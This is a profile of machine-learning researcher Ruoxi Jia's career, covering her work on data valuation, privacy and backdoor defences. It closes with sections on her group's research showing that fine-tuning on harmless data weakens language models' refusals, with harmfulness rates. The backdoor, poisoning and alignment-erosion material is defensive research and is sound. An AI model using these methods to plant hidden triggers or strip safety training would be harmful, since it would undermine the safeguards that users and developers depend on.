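# Ruoxi Jia: career and research from Berkeley to Virginia Tech

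## Berkeley, 2013 to 2020: from building sensors to the value of data

Ruoxi Jia is a machine learning researcher at Virginia Tech, where she directs the Responsible Data Science Lab. Her best-known work is about how much each piece of training data contributes to a model, how attackers can corrupt that data or extract it from a trained model, and how easily a language model loses its training to refuse harmful requests. She came to these questions from electrical engineering, through research on heating and lighting in buildings.

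Jia earned a bachelor's degree in microelectronics from Peking University in 2013, according to the Virginia Tech profile *Enabling Responsible Data Science*. She completed a Ph.D. in electrical engineering and computer sciences at UC Berkeley in 2018, according to the Sanghani Center, Virginia Tech's institute for AI and data analytics. She stayed at Berkeley as a postdoctoral fellow in computer science until 2020, when she moved to Virginia Tech. The center also lists her fellowships, which were the Okamatsu Fellowship, the 8108 Alumni Fellowship and the Chiang Fellowship, an award for graduate students in manufacturing and engineering. In 2017 she was selected for Rising Stars in EECS, a workshop that prepares women in the field for academic careers.

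Her thesis is titled *Accountable Data Fusion and Privacy Preservation Techniques in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Cyber-physical systems use software to sense and control physical equipment. Costas Spanos, of Berkeley's electrical engineering department, co-authored every paper from 2014 to 2017 listed on her dblp bibliography page, *Ruoxi Jia 0001*. Dawn Song, also of Berkeley, is first listed there as a co-author in 2019, during Jia's postdoc. Both wrote papers with her over several years. Her doctoral adviser is not named in the university profiles.

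### Counting people in buildings

Jia's early papers developed ways to detect people indoors. One used power monitoring to infer whether someone was present, and another used acoustic signatures to work out which room someone was in. The purpose was to save energy. Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) account for more than half of the energy buildings use, and studies had found savings of up to 40% when the system responds to how many people are in each room.

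The work made her uneasy. She told Virginia Tech that anyone who monitors a building's occupancy can easily infer "an occupant's habits, interests, and relationships". An occupancy sensor reports only a headcount, but *Privacy-Enhanced Architecture for Occupancy-based HVAC Control* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2016) explains how headcounts can still identify people. If one of two people leaves a room, the counts don't show which one. But if the count in a private office then goes up by one, the office directory very probably does. Earlier research had recovered individual movements from such counts with more than 90% accuracy.

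The paper, which Jia wrote with Roy Dong, Shankar Sastry and Spanos, proposes falsifying the counts slightly before anyone stores or transmits them. The building manager picks the number to report at random, using a table of probabilities for each true count. Choosing the table is difficult because heavy distortion protects people but makes the controller heat and cool the wrong rooms, while light distortion leaves people unprotected.

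To measure the privacy side, the team used mutual information, a quantity from information theory:

$$I(X;V) = H(X) - H(X \mid V)$$

Here $X$ is people's locations, $V$ is the reported counts, and $H$ measures uncertainty. The difference is how much seeing the reported counts reduces an observer's uncertainty about people's locations. The method then finds the table that minimizes this difference while keeping the expected extra cost of running the system below a limit the manager sets. The table must also keep the room temperature close to what it would have been with true counts, so that errors don't accumulate from one control decision to the next. This optimization problem is convex, so standard software can solve it efficiently.

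Jia and her co-authors tried this on recorded movements of four people in a 15-zone office, with a simulated HVAC system. Their attacker was an insider who knew the building directory, each person's movement habits and the distortion table. Given the true counts, this attacker located people correctly 96.81% of the time. Because people spend most of the day outside the office, an attacker who always guesses "outside the building" is right 77% of the time, so only accuracy above that level reflects a loss of privacy. As the manager allowed more distortion, the attacker's accuracy fell towards 77%. The simulated rooms stayed within their comfort range of 24 to 26°C at every setting, but the distortion generally raised running costs.

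The optimised noise also beat cruder alternatives, such as reporting a random number or following a fixed schedule. Its advantage over buying an inaccurate sensor was small when the distortion was light but grew when the manager wanted strong privacy. These results came from only four people, but the methods ranked in the same order in a larger test with 15 synthetic occupants. That test also showed that individuals become harder to pick out in a crowd even without added noise.

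Jia and colleagues regarded encryption, the other obvious remedy, as a complement because it does not protect against insiders who can read the decrypted data. *A Privacy-Preserving Framework for Cloud-Based HVAC Control* (2023) examines homomorphic encryption, which partly meets this objection by letting a remote controller compute on readings without decrypting them. One of its drawbacks is that engineers must first rewrite the control law as additions and multiplications. In the same work, a neural network estimated occupancy from carbon dioxide levels, and its estimates closely tracked the true numbers, so removing the people-counters would not have solved the problem Jia had noticed.

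### What a piece of data is worth

The HVAC paper quantified what is lost when information is withheld. Data valuation addresses the same tradeoff by measuring the benefit of supplying data. It assigns each piece of training data, or each contributor, a number for how much it helps a model. Jia began working on this in graduate school, since her thesis contains one of the techniques described below.

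*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) describes a system the team was building with a large American hospital. Patients would submit part of their medical records to a data market, and analysts would pay to train models on them. The team needed a way to split that payment among the patients.

The split starts from a utility function, $U$, which assigns any group of contributors a score, such as the test accuracy of a model trained only on that group's data. Suppose there are two contributors, A and B. A's data alone scores 0.6, B's alone scores 0.5, both together score 0.8, and no data scores 0. How much of the 0.8 is due to A?

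It depends on who came first. If A joins first, A adds 0.6 and B then adds only 0.2. If B joins first, B adds 0.5 and A adds 0.3. Averaging over the two orders gives A 0.45 and B 0.35, and these sum to 0.8. That average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way of dividing the gains from any joint effort. For $N$ contributors, who together form the set $I$, contributor $i$ receives

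$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \subseteq I \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}\left[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\right]$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to a group $S$ that does not include $i$. The fractions in front give each group size the same total weight, split equally among the groups of that size.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the contributors' values add up to the full score, a contributor's values for two separate tasks add up to the value for the two tasks combined, contributors who add the same to every group get equal values, and those who never add anything get zero. A simpler rule, which removes one contributor and measures how far the score drops, fails the first condition. In the example, it gives A 0.3 and B 0.2, which leaves 0.3 of the 0.8 unassigned. Scaling the values up would fill the gap, but Jia and colleagues prove that the scaled version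 generally fails the second condition.

Applied to training data, the rule is called Data Shapley. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou published a version in 2019, as did Jia's team. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) credits Ghorbani and Zou with the idea, and Jia's two 2019 papers with additional approximation methods and then an exact method for a special case. Jia's later writing credits both teams with starting this line of work.

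The obstacle is the number of possible groups, which doubles with each additional contributor. Two contributors form four groups, counting the empty one. Ten form 1,024, and twenty form more than a million. Scoring each group requires training a separate model, so a hundred patients would take about 10³⁰ trainings.

### Two methods from 2019, and their corrections

Jia's two 2019 papers aim to reduce this computation. Her co-authors on both included Spanos, Song, Bo Li of the University of Illinois, and David Dao and Ce Zhang of ETH Zurich. The first paper appeared at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. The Singapore building-efficiency programme that had funded the HVAC work also supported it.

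The existing remedy was permutation sampling, which adds contributors one at a time in random orders and averages the change in score from adding each one. Guaranteeing a fixed level of accuracy across all $N$ values requires scoring on the order of $N^2 \log N$ models. Much of this computation is wasted because each score helps estimate the values of at most two contributors.

Jia and colleagues borrowed an idea from group testing, which pools many items into one test to avoid testing each separately. Their estimator picks a group size at random, favouring very small and very large groups, then draws a random group of contributors of that size. It trains a model on the group's data, scores the model, and records who was in the group. After many rounds, it estimates the difference between any two contributors' Shapley values by weighting the scores of the groups that contained one but not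 the other. A final step finds a set of values that fits all the differences and adds up to the full score.

This reduces the requirement to the order of $N(\log N)^2$. For a thousand contributors, with natural logarithms and no constant factors, that means scoring roughly 48,000 models instead of 6.9 million. The acknowledgements thank Tan Pin Lin and Feng Mingling for helping to correct the calculation in an earlier version of the paper.

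Even 48,000 trainings is too many for a large model, so the paper also presents faster methods for special cases. One uses influence functions, formulas that estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if a data point were added or removed, but the estimates are no longer guaranteed to be accurate.

Four years later, Jia returned to the group-testing estimator with Jiachen T. Wang of Princeton. In *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023), they tighten the analysis and simplify the method with the technique from Jia's thesis. They add a fictional contributor whose data never changes any score. Its Shapley value is zero by definition, so the estimator only has to measure how much each real contributor's value differs from it. This takes $N$ comparisons instead of $N(N-1)/2$.

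In the note, Wang and Jia also acknowledge the method's weakness. A group that contains both members of a pair, or neither, adds nothing to the estimate of their difference. Most groups are like that, and the useful share shrinks in proportion to $1/\log N$. Several later studies had found no observable advantage over permutation sampling in practice, and the improved version showed no clear advantage either. Wang and Jia attribute this to permutation sampling measuring each contributor's addition directly, which makes its estimates less noisy when $N$ is small. In the 2019 experiments, group testing had run several orders of magnitude faster on large training sets, but the team had built its sets of more than 900 images by duplicating the same 900. The theoretical guarantee still holds, but it gives a practitioner with a modest data set little reason to switch from permutation sampling.

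The second 2019 paper has held up better. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019), published in the database journal PVLDB, covers only one kind of model, the K-nearest-neighbour classifier, but gives exact Shapley values for it. This classifier labels a new item using the K training items most similar to it. Adding a training item that is far from the new one makes no difference to most groups of training items, because they already contain K closer ones. Nearly all the terms in the Shapley formula can therefore be skipped or counted in bulk.

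What remains is a short recursion. Sort the $N$ training points by their distance from a test item, with point 1 the nearest. Write $c_i = 1$ if point $i$ carries the correct label for that item and $c_i = 0$ if it does not. Then, provided there are at least K points,

$$s_N = \frac{c_N}{N}, \qquad s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

In an example with three points and K = 1, the nearest and farthest points have the right label and the middle one has the wrong label. The farthest point gets 1/3, the middle one gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The total is 1, the score of the full set. The mislabelled point has a negative value because it turns a right answer into a wrong one when added to the farthest point alone, and it never improves any group. This makes data valuation useful for cleaning data as well as for paying people.

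Sorting is the only slow step, so the calculation takes time proportional to $N \log N$ for each test item. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on data sets of up to 10 million points, and the exact method was up to a thousand times faster than the sampling baseline. An approximate version, which uses hashing to find near neighbours without a full sort, was a further 4.6 times faster on 10 million Flickr images.

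The restrictions matter for the data market that motivated the work. If closer neighbours count for more in the vote, exact computation takes on the order of $N^K$ steps. If each of $M$ sellers supplies many data points, it takes on the order of $M^K$ steps. The fast result is therefore better suited to the hospital's case, in which each patient contributes one record, than to a market of companies selling whole databases.

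Wang and Jia (2023) correct this paper in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*. The 2019 utility function divides the number of correct neighbours by K even when a group has fewer than K points. With K = 5, a single correctly labelled point scores 0.2, although a classifier using only that point would give the correct label a probability of 1. The revised function divides by the number of neighbours present, and gives an empty group the accuracy of a random guess instead of zero. The new recursion is longer but takes the same $N \log N$ time, and it detects mislabelled data better on most of the data sets they tried. Wang and Jia also replace the analysis behind the hashing shortcut, which had relied on another team's theorem that holds only if every training point is equally far from every test point.

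### Paying people for data

In February 2020, Jia presented both methods to a wider audience in *What is my data worth?* (Jia, 2020). She starts from the argument of some economists and politicians that companies should pay people for their data, and considers how much they should pay. Existing markets price data per query, by attributes such as its age, or by auction. She objects that these schemes ignore what the data is used for. A patient's record is worth more to a model that predicts that patient's disease than to one that predicts something else. The price should reflect this, as well as the data's quality, since some sources supply data that makes a model worse.

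The article does not argue that people should be paid for their data, but Jia appears to support the idea. Virginia Tech's profile of her describes her ideal future as one in which people are paid for their data and the data stays safe from attack.

The Shapley value only divides a sum of money; the buyer and sellers must still agree on how large the sum should be. Data can also be copied, as Jia stresses in the profile, which can change how the sum is divided. Suppose that A, in the example above, submits the same data again under another name, and that the copy adds nothing to any model that already has the original. The formula now counts three contributors, and A's two identities receive 0.25 each. A's total rises from 0.45 to 0.5, and B's share falls from 0.35 to 0.3.

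## Building the Virginia Tech group, 2020 to 2023

Jia joined Virginia Tech's Bradley Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering as an assistant professor in 2020 and became a faculty member of the Sanghani Center in 2021. According to the Sanghani Center, she was teaching a course called "Trustworthy Machine Learning" at the time and recruiting at every level from undergraduates to postdocs. Because of COVID-19, she offered to work with new members remotely.

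University announcements from these years refer only to Jia's "group" or "team". On her homepage, she calls it the Responsible Data Science Lab, or ReDS Lab, but gives no date for the name.

### Students and collaborators

Among the early doctoral students, Yi Zeng worked mainly on backdoors in image models and later led much of the group's research on language-model safety. Si Chen studied model inversion, and Myeongseob Ko worked on detecting privacy attacks. According to the Sanghani Center's *Feiyang Kang* profile, Kang was interested in data valuation and in detecting changes in data over time.

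Hoang Anh Just came from Gettysburg College with a degree in computer science and mathematics. Jia introduced him to data valuation. He told the Sanghani Center (2023) that the topic intrigued him because data is everywhere but "we barely know their actual value". He expected to graduate in 2026 and hoped to become a professor.

Ming Jin and Lingjuan Lyu also appear on many of the group's papers. Jin had written papers with Jia since 2014, when both worked with Spanos on detecting people in buildings. Jin is now an assistant professor in Jia's department, according to Virginia Tech's *Ming Jin awarded faculty fellowship* (2025). Lyu, a privacy and security researcher at Sony AI, co-authored seven of the published papers that dblp lists for Jia in 2022 and 2023.

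Jia's first two papers with Jiachen T. Wang, who published as Tianhao Wang until 2022, date from September 2020. One adapts the Shapley value to federated learning, in which many devices or organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. The other concerns model inversion. There is no public record of how Jia and Wang met, but Song and Ce Zhang co-authored the federated learning paper, so they may have met through Jia's Berkeley collaborators. Wang later corrected the 2019 valuation papers with Jia.

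### Limiting what a model gives away

Model inversion reconstructs private training data, such as faces, from a trained model. Researchers already knew that simple models were vulnerable, and Jia and her colleagues showed that deep neural networks are too.

Wang, Zhang and Jia (2021) proposed a defence in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*. It uses mutual information, the same measure of leakage as Jia's HVAC paper. A face recognition model only has to name the person in a photograph, but its exact confidence scores also vary with other details of the image. The defence discourages the model from passing on this surplus. It trains the model to minimize

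$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\hat{Y}, Y)\right] + \lambda\, I(X;\hat{Y})$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the correct label and $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The second is the amount of information the prediction carries about the input, and the designer sets its weight, $\lambda$.

The second term is too hard to compute exactly for a deep network, so the method uses a substitute. The network converts each input into a noisy internal code, $Z$, and makes its prediction from $Z$ alone. The prediction can't contain more information about the input than $Z$ does, so limiting the information in $Z$ also limits the information in the prediction. Training limits it by pushing the distribution of $Z$ for every input towards one fixed distribution. If all inputs produced the same distribution, $Z$ would contain no information about any of them.

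The paper also explains why differential privacy, a standard protection, had done little against model inversion in earlier experiments. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model. But if the training set contains a hundred photographs of one person, the model can learn that person's face even though each photograph has little influence.

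Wang, Zhang and Jia tested their defence on linear regression, decision trees and neural networks, and found that it balanced privacy and accuracy better than earlier defences. A prediction that carried no information about the input would be perfectly private but useless, so someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy, as the building manager did with running costs.

### Removing backdoors

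Privacy attacks extract data from a model, while data poisoning corrupts training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Jia told Virginia Tech that engineers can put an explicit boundary around a traditional computer system, but a machine learning system takes its most important ingredient, data, from the outside world.

Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a car's vision system might recognise ordinary stop signs but mistake one with a particular sticker for a speed limit sign, so testing it on ordinary images wouldn't reveal the problem.

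In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found that many backdoor triggers add unusually abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. A detector that looked for these changes had a detection rate of 98.5% and required no information about the attack or the model. However, they also showed that an attacker could design smoother triggers.

A model's owner may also need to repair a model that already has a backdoor, without knowing what the trigger looks like. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) address this in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*. Their method, I-BAU, needs the model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. It solves

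$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and the $x_i$ are the $n$ clean images with labels $y_i$. The inner problem looks for a single pattern $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that causes the most errors when added to all the images. This pattern stands in for the unknown trigger. The outer problem changes the weights so that the model still gives the right labels when the pattern is present.

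Earlier methods treated these as separate problems: find a pattern, hold it fixed, retrain the model, and repeat. But the most harmful pattern changes whenever the weights do. I-BAU takes this into account when it calculates how to adjust the weights:

$$\frac{dH}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta}+\left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial \delta}$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing the weights. The second is the indirect effect, through the change in the pattern. If the search had reached an exact peak inside the size limit, $\partial H/\partial\delta$ would be zero, and so would the second term. In practice the search stops early, so leaving out the second term introduces an error. The implicit function theorem from calculus gives a way to estimate $d\delta/d\theta$ without repeating the search for each possible change in the weights.

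The team compared I-BAU with six other defences on two image data sets. It usually matched or beat the best of them, and when the attack had a single target class, it was more than 13 times as fast as the most efficient alternative. It still worked with only 100 clean images, when none of the other defences gave acceptable results. Its formula assumes that one pattern of limited size works on every image, so it is less suited to triggers that vary from image to image.

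### Finding data to trust

I-BAU depends on those clean images, but a developer who collects all the training data from the internet may not have any that are known to be clean. In *Meta-Sift*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested five defences that rely on a clean set by mixing poisoned examples into that set. Their performance fell sharply even when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned.

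Neither existing automated tools nor people inspecting the images could select clean data accurately enough, and many of their selections were worse than random. This is a serious problem for the defences, since a developer who had checked the data by hand might reasonably have felt safe.

Meta-Sift relies on the fact that poisoning changes the data's distribution, so a model trained only on clean examples should do badly on the poisoned ones. The method looks for a subset that, when used to train a model, gives that model a high error on everything left out. This is another two-level problem, because evaluating a subset requires training a model on it. Trying every subset would be impossible, so Meta-Sift gives the examples adjustable weights and improves the weights and the model together.

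In a wide range of poisoning settings, every example that Meta-Sift selected was clean. It doesn't find all the clean data, but the sets it produced were large enough for existing defences to work. The main uncertainty is whether this would hold against an attacker whose poisoned data closely matched the clean distribution.

In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used model inversion to help the defender. Their method reconstructs training-like images from the compromised model and uses them in place of clean data to remove the backdoor. The images must look realistic, and the model's predictions on them must remain stable when the images or the model's weights change slightly. With these more stable reconstructions, removal worked at least as well as with the same number of real clean images.

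### Valuing data before choosing a model

Most Shapley-based methods need many rounds of training, and the values they give depend on the model. A buyer who hasn't yet chosen a model needs another way to compare data.

*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) offers one. It compares the training data with a validation set, a smaller collection of trusted examples that represent the intended task. The comparison uses optimal transport, which measures the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another, like moving a pile of earth into a new shape. The cost of matching a training example $(x,y)$ with a validation example $(x',y')$ is

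$$d(x,x') + c\,W(y,y')$$

The first part is the distance between the examples' features. The second is the distance between their classes, where $W(y,y')$ is itself an optimal transport distance between the training images labelled $y$ and the validation images labelled $y'$, and $c$ sets the weight of this class distance. Suppose someone has labelled a picture of a cat "truck". Matching it with validation cats gives a large distance because the classes differ, and matching it with validation trucks also gives a large distance because the images differ.

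The total cost, $\mathrm{OT}$, measures how poorly the training set suits the task. To score individual examples, LAVA calculates how the total would change if one example counted for slightly more and all the others for slightly less. Standard software for optimal transport already produces a number $f_i$ for each training example as part of its solution. With $N$ examples, the score is

$$s_i = f_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i} f_j$$

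If three examples have $f$ values of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.3, their scores are −0.6, −0.45 and 1.05. Giving the third example more weight would move the training set further from the validation set, so it is the one to inspect. Lower scores are better here, unlike with Shapley values.

Just and colleagues tested LAVA on several kinds of bad data, including wrong labels, noisy images, poisoned examples and backdoors. It detected them significantly better than the leading valuation methods did and ran orders of magnitude faster. Just told the Sanghani Center that valuation based on training a model is "expensive, noise-sensitive, and often impractical".

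The theory behind LAVA is weaker than these results might suggest. Just and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a small transport distance limits how much worse a model can do on the validation set than on its training data. This limit doesn't guarantee that an example with a better score will improve every model. For images, LAVA doesn't train a model for each valuation, but it still depends on an existing neural network to produce the features it compares. The validation set also has to be clean, the same requirement that led to Meta-Sift.

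### When training is noisy

LAVA avoids the randomness of training because it doesn't train a model. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), by Wang and Jia, keeps the utility function but combines its scores differently. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which processes the data in random batches, so training twice on the same data can give different accuracies. The difference can be larger than the effect of adding one example. Wang and Jia found that Shapley values could rank the same data differently from one run to the next.

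The Shapley value is especially sensitive to random variation in model scores because it gives every group size the same total weight. With ten contributors, a contributor can join an empty group in only one way, and that comparison has a weight of 1/10. There are 126 ways to join a group of four, and each has a weight of 1/1,260. If random variation raises the score of a model trained on the contributor's data alone by 0.02, the contributor's Shapley value rises by 0.002. The simpler remove-one method is even more sensitive because it puts all the weight on a single comparison.

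The Banzhaf value, an older idea from the study of voting power, gives every group the same weight:

$$b_i=\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq I\setminus\{i\}}\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\right]$$

With ten contributors, each comparison has a weight of 1/512, so the same error of 0.02 changes the value by only about 0.00004. Wang and Jia define a safety margin as roughly the largest amount of noise that cannot reverse the ranking of two data points whose contributions clearly differ. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin among semivalues, a family of averaging rules that includes the Shapley value and the remove-one method.

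Equal weights also make the value easier to estimate. Researchers can train and score a model on each of many random groups, then subtract the average score of the groups without contributor $i$ from the average score of the groups with $i$. Every score helps estimate every contributor's value. The number of models needed for $N$ contributors grows on the order of $N\log N$. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 6,900 models for a thousand contributors, compared with 48,000 for group testing. In experiments, the Banzhaf value did better than the other semivalues at detecting wrong labels and weighting training examples.

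The drawback is that the values no longer have to add up to the full score. In the earlier example, A submitted the same data under two names, and the full score was 0.8. The Banzhaf value gives each of A's identities 0.225 and gives B 0.275, for a total of 0.725. A's combined value is still 0.45, whereas under the Shapley value the copy increased it. But a market that scaled these values up to pay out the full sum would give A about 0.50 and B about 0.30, almost the same as the Shapley split. The Banzhaf value is therefore good for ranking or cleaning data, but its advantage for dividing money is less clear.

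### Grants and awards

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation gave Jia a Faculty Early Career Development (CAREER) award, its most prestigious award for early-career faculty. The grant provides $500,000 over five years to develop reliable data valuation methods that work on large data sets. Two students, Kang and Just, worked with her on the project. The teaching plan focuses on new undergraduate machine learning courses in the first two years and on school pupils in the last three.

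Jia explained the purpose of the research to Virginia Tech with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". She wanted a quantitative way to tell which data is more valuable, so that developers can choose what to train on. She also hoped that payment would encourage private owners to share data that developers can't otherwise get. Her 2020 article had concentrated on dividing the money fairly. She had discussed the research with Google Research and Sony AI, among others.

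Amazon supported several of the group's projects through a joint programme with Virginia Tech that began in 2022. That October, Virginia Tech (2022) named Zeng one of the programme's first two Amazon Fellows and announced funding for two projects involving Jia. One, with Peng Gao of the computer science department, aimed to monitor the queries a model receives and detect attempts to extract private information from it. Ko, Gao, Jia and others published PrivMon, a system that does this, in 2023. The other project, with Yalin Sagduyu of the university's National Security Institute, aimed to protect federated learning from backdoors.

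In September 2023, Virginia Tech (2023) announced a third project, on deciding which data to acquire and which to discard. Rose Hu, the head of Jia's department, later wrote in an award nomination for Jia that Amazon Alexa had adopted Jia's data sourcing techniques to help with its internal data selection (quoted in Virginia Tech's *Early Career Scholarly Impact Awardees*, 2025). Hu was writing in support of Jia and, in the quoted passage, doesn't say how much the techniques helped.

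In 2024 Jia and her colleague Wenjie Xiong received the College of Engineering's Dean's Award for Outstanding New Assistant Professor, according to Virginia Tech's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The award recognizes recently hired faculty for their scholarship, research and teaching. That October, Virginia Tech (2024) announced Amazon funding for another of Jia's projects, on foundation models, large models that other developers adapt for their own uses. Jia proposed to remove harmful content that a model had learned in its original training, build safety constraints into fine-tuning, and keep monitoring the model once it was in use.

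## Language-model safety and the Princeton collaboration, 2023 to 2025

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Its developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's rules, a step called safety alignment.

Jia's group had worked on language models before 2023, mostly on privacy. In *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2022), Weiyan Shi, Jia and their co-authors protected only the sensitive words in a text, because most of the words in, for example, an email identify nobody. In 2023 the group turned to whether a model's safety alignment survives further training.

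### Working with Princeton

According to dblp, Jia had been publishing with Prateek Mittal, a security researcher at Princeton, since 2022. Their first joint papers, with Jiachen T. Wang as first author, were about differential privacy.

The collaboration's main paper on language models is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The three lead authors were Xiangyu Qi and Tinghao Xie of Princeton and Yi Zeng from Jia's group. Mittal and Peter Henderson, who was then at Stanford and later moved to Princeton, advised the project jointly. Jia and Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research are listed as co-authors but as neither lead authors nor advisers, and the paper gives no further detail about who did what. Jia's lab used funding from the National Science Foundation and from Amazon's programme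 with Virginia Tech, and OpenAI gave the team research credits.

### Harmless data, harmful answers

Companies often fine-tune a general model for their own purposes, such as tutoring, and might reasonably assume that the result will be safe because the developer has already aligned the original. Qi and colleagues tested this assumption on two models widely used in 2023. One was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are private. Customers upload their data and OpenAI does the training. At the time, customers could choose only the number of passes through the data. The other was Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone can download. The team fine-tuned it using Meta's official recipe.

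Fine-tuning looks for a change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, that solves

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the aligned model's weights. Each of the $m$ examples has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message $u_i$ and a desired answer $a_i$. The formula makes the desired answers more likely. If the data contains no harmful requests, the formula doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse them.

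The team used three public data sets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers. LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images, and the team used it only with Llama, after connecting the model to an image encoder.

To measure safety, they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 then read the policy, each request and the model's answer, and scored the answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. After a single pass through each data set, it had risen in every case:

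| Model | Data set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on Alpaca, its fully harmful answers rose from 18 to 105. The starting rates differ because each data set has its own system prompt, but the team kept each prompt the same before and after training. Deliberately harmful training data did much more damage, removing most of the safety alignment from both models.

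The result depends on GPT-4's ratings, so the team compared them with other methods. A search for refusal phrases also showed a large rise in harmful answers after GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca, from 11.2% to 44.6%. But this method can wrongly count harmless answers as harmful. It did so when a user asked for an article linking vaccines to autism and one model wrote an article concluding that there was no link, which GPT-4 correctly rated as harmless. Standard moderation filters flagged less than 2% of the answers after fine-tuning, since they mainly detect toxic or explicit language and miss content such as instructions for fraud.

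Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes through the data did not. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% after one pass to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suspect that the rate fell not because the model was becoming safe again, but because it had overfitted to the training examples and become worse at answering harmful requests.

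They offered two explanations for the loss of safety, but their experiments did not distinguish between them. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns something new. The other was a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, since examples that always reward a helpful answer may push the model towards compliance.

The damage also varied by category. Safeguards against malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones. Developers may have included fewer examples of these categories in their safety training, or the original training text may have been uneven.

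### The first attempts at a remedy

The team tried mixing refusal examples into the Alpaca data. With 250 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them. With 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. The lowest of these rates was still more than three times the original 5.5%.

Screening customers' data does not solve this problem, because harmless data contains nothing to flag. Retesting the model after fine-tuning is more promising and would have caught every case in the table, but an attacker can plant a backdoor that standard tests do not trigger. Qi and colleagues therefore recommended combining technical measures with licence terms that require safety checks before anyone releases a fine-tuned model. They also told OpenAI about the results before publishing them.

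### Why alignment gives way

Later research has made simple forgetting look like a less likely explanation. In 2025, Qi and others found that alignment mainly affects the first few words of an answer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews this explanation and several others. Some researchers have found that safety depends on a small share of a model's weights, and others that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behavior learned in their original training, which used far more data than alignment did.

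If safety depends on so few weights, why does unrelated training disturb them? Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical answer. They treat the weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, where only a few directions matter much for safety. For a small change in the weights, the loss of safe behaviour is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

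where $F$ measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to movement in each direction. Training on mathematics problems might start out at right angles to the sensitive directions and so appear safe. But the path of training bends. After training time $t$, the change in the weights is approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g$$

where $g$ is the slope of the fine-tuning loss at the start. The first term is a straight line that avoids the sensitive directions. The second is the bend, which can lead into them. Movement in those directions then grows with $t^2$, and the damage depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with $t^4$. Doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

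This law applies only early in training, and only if the path bends towards the sensitive directions. The main proof also assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned, although Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions are enough. Their experiments tested a related score for how much fine-tuning changes a model in the sensitive directions, not the fourth-power law itself. When all the weights were free to change, the score separated most of the dangerous data sets from the safe ones. It did not work clearly for LoRA, a very common method that uses less computing power because it trains only a small set of added weights.

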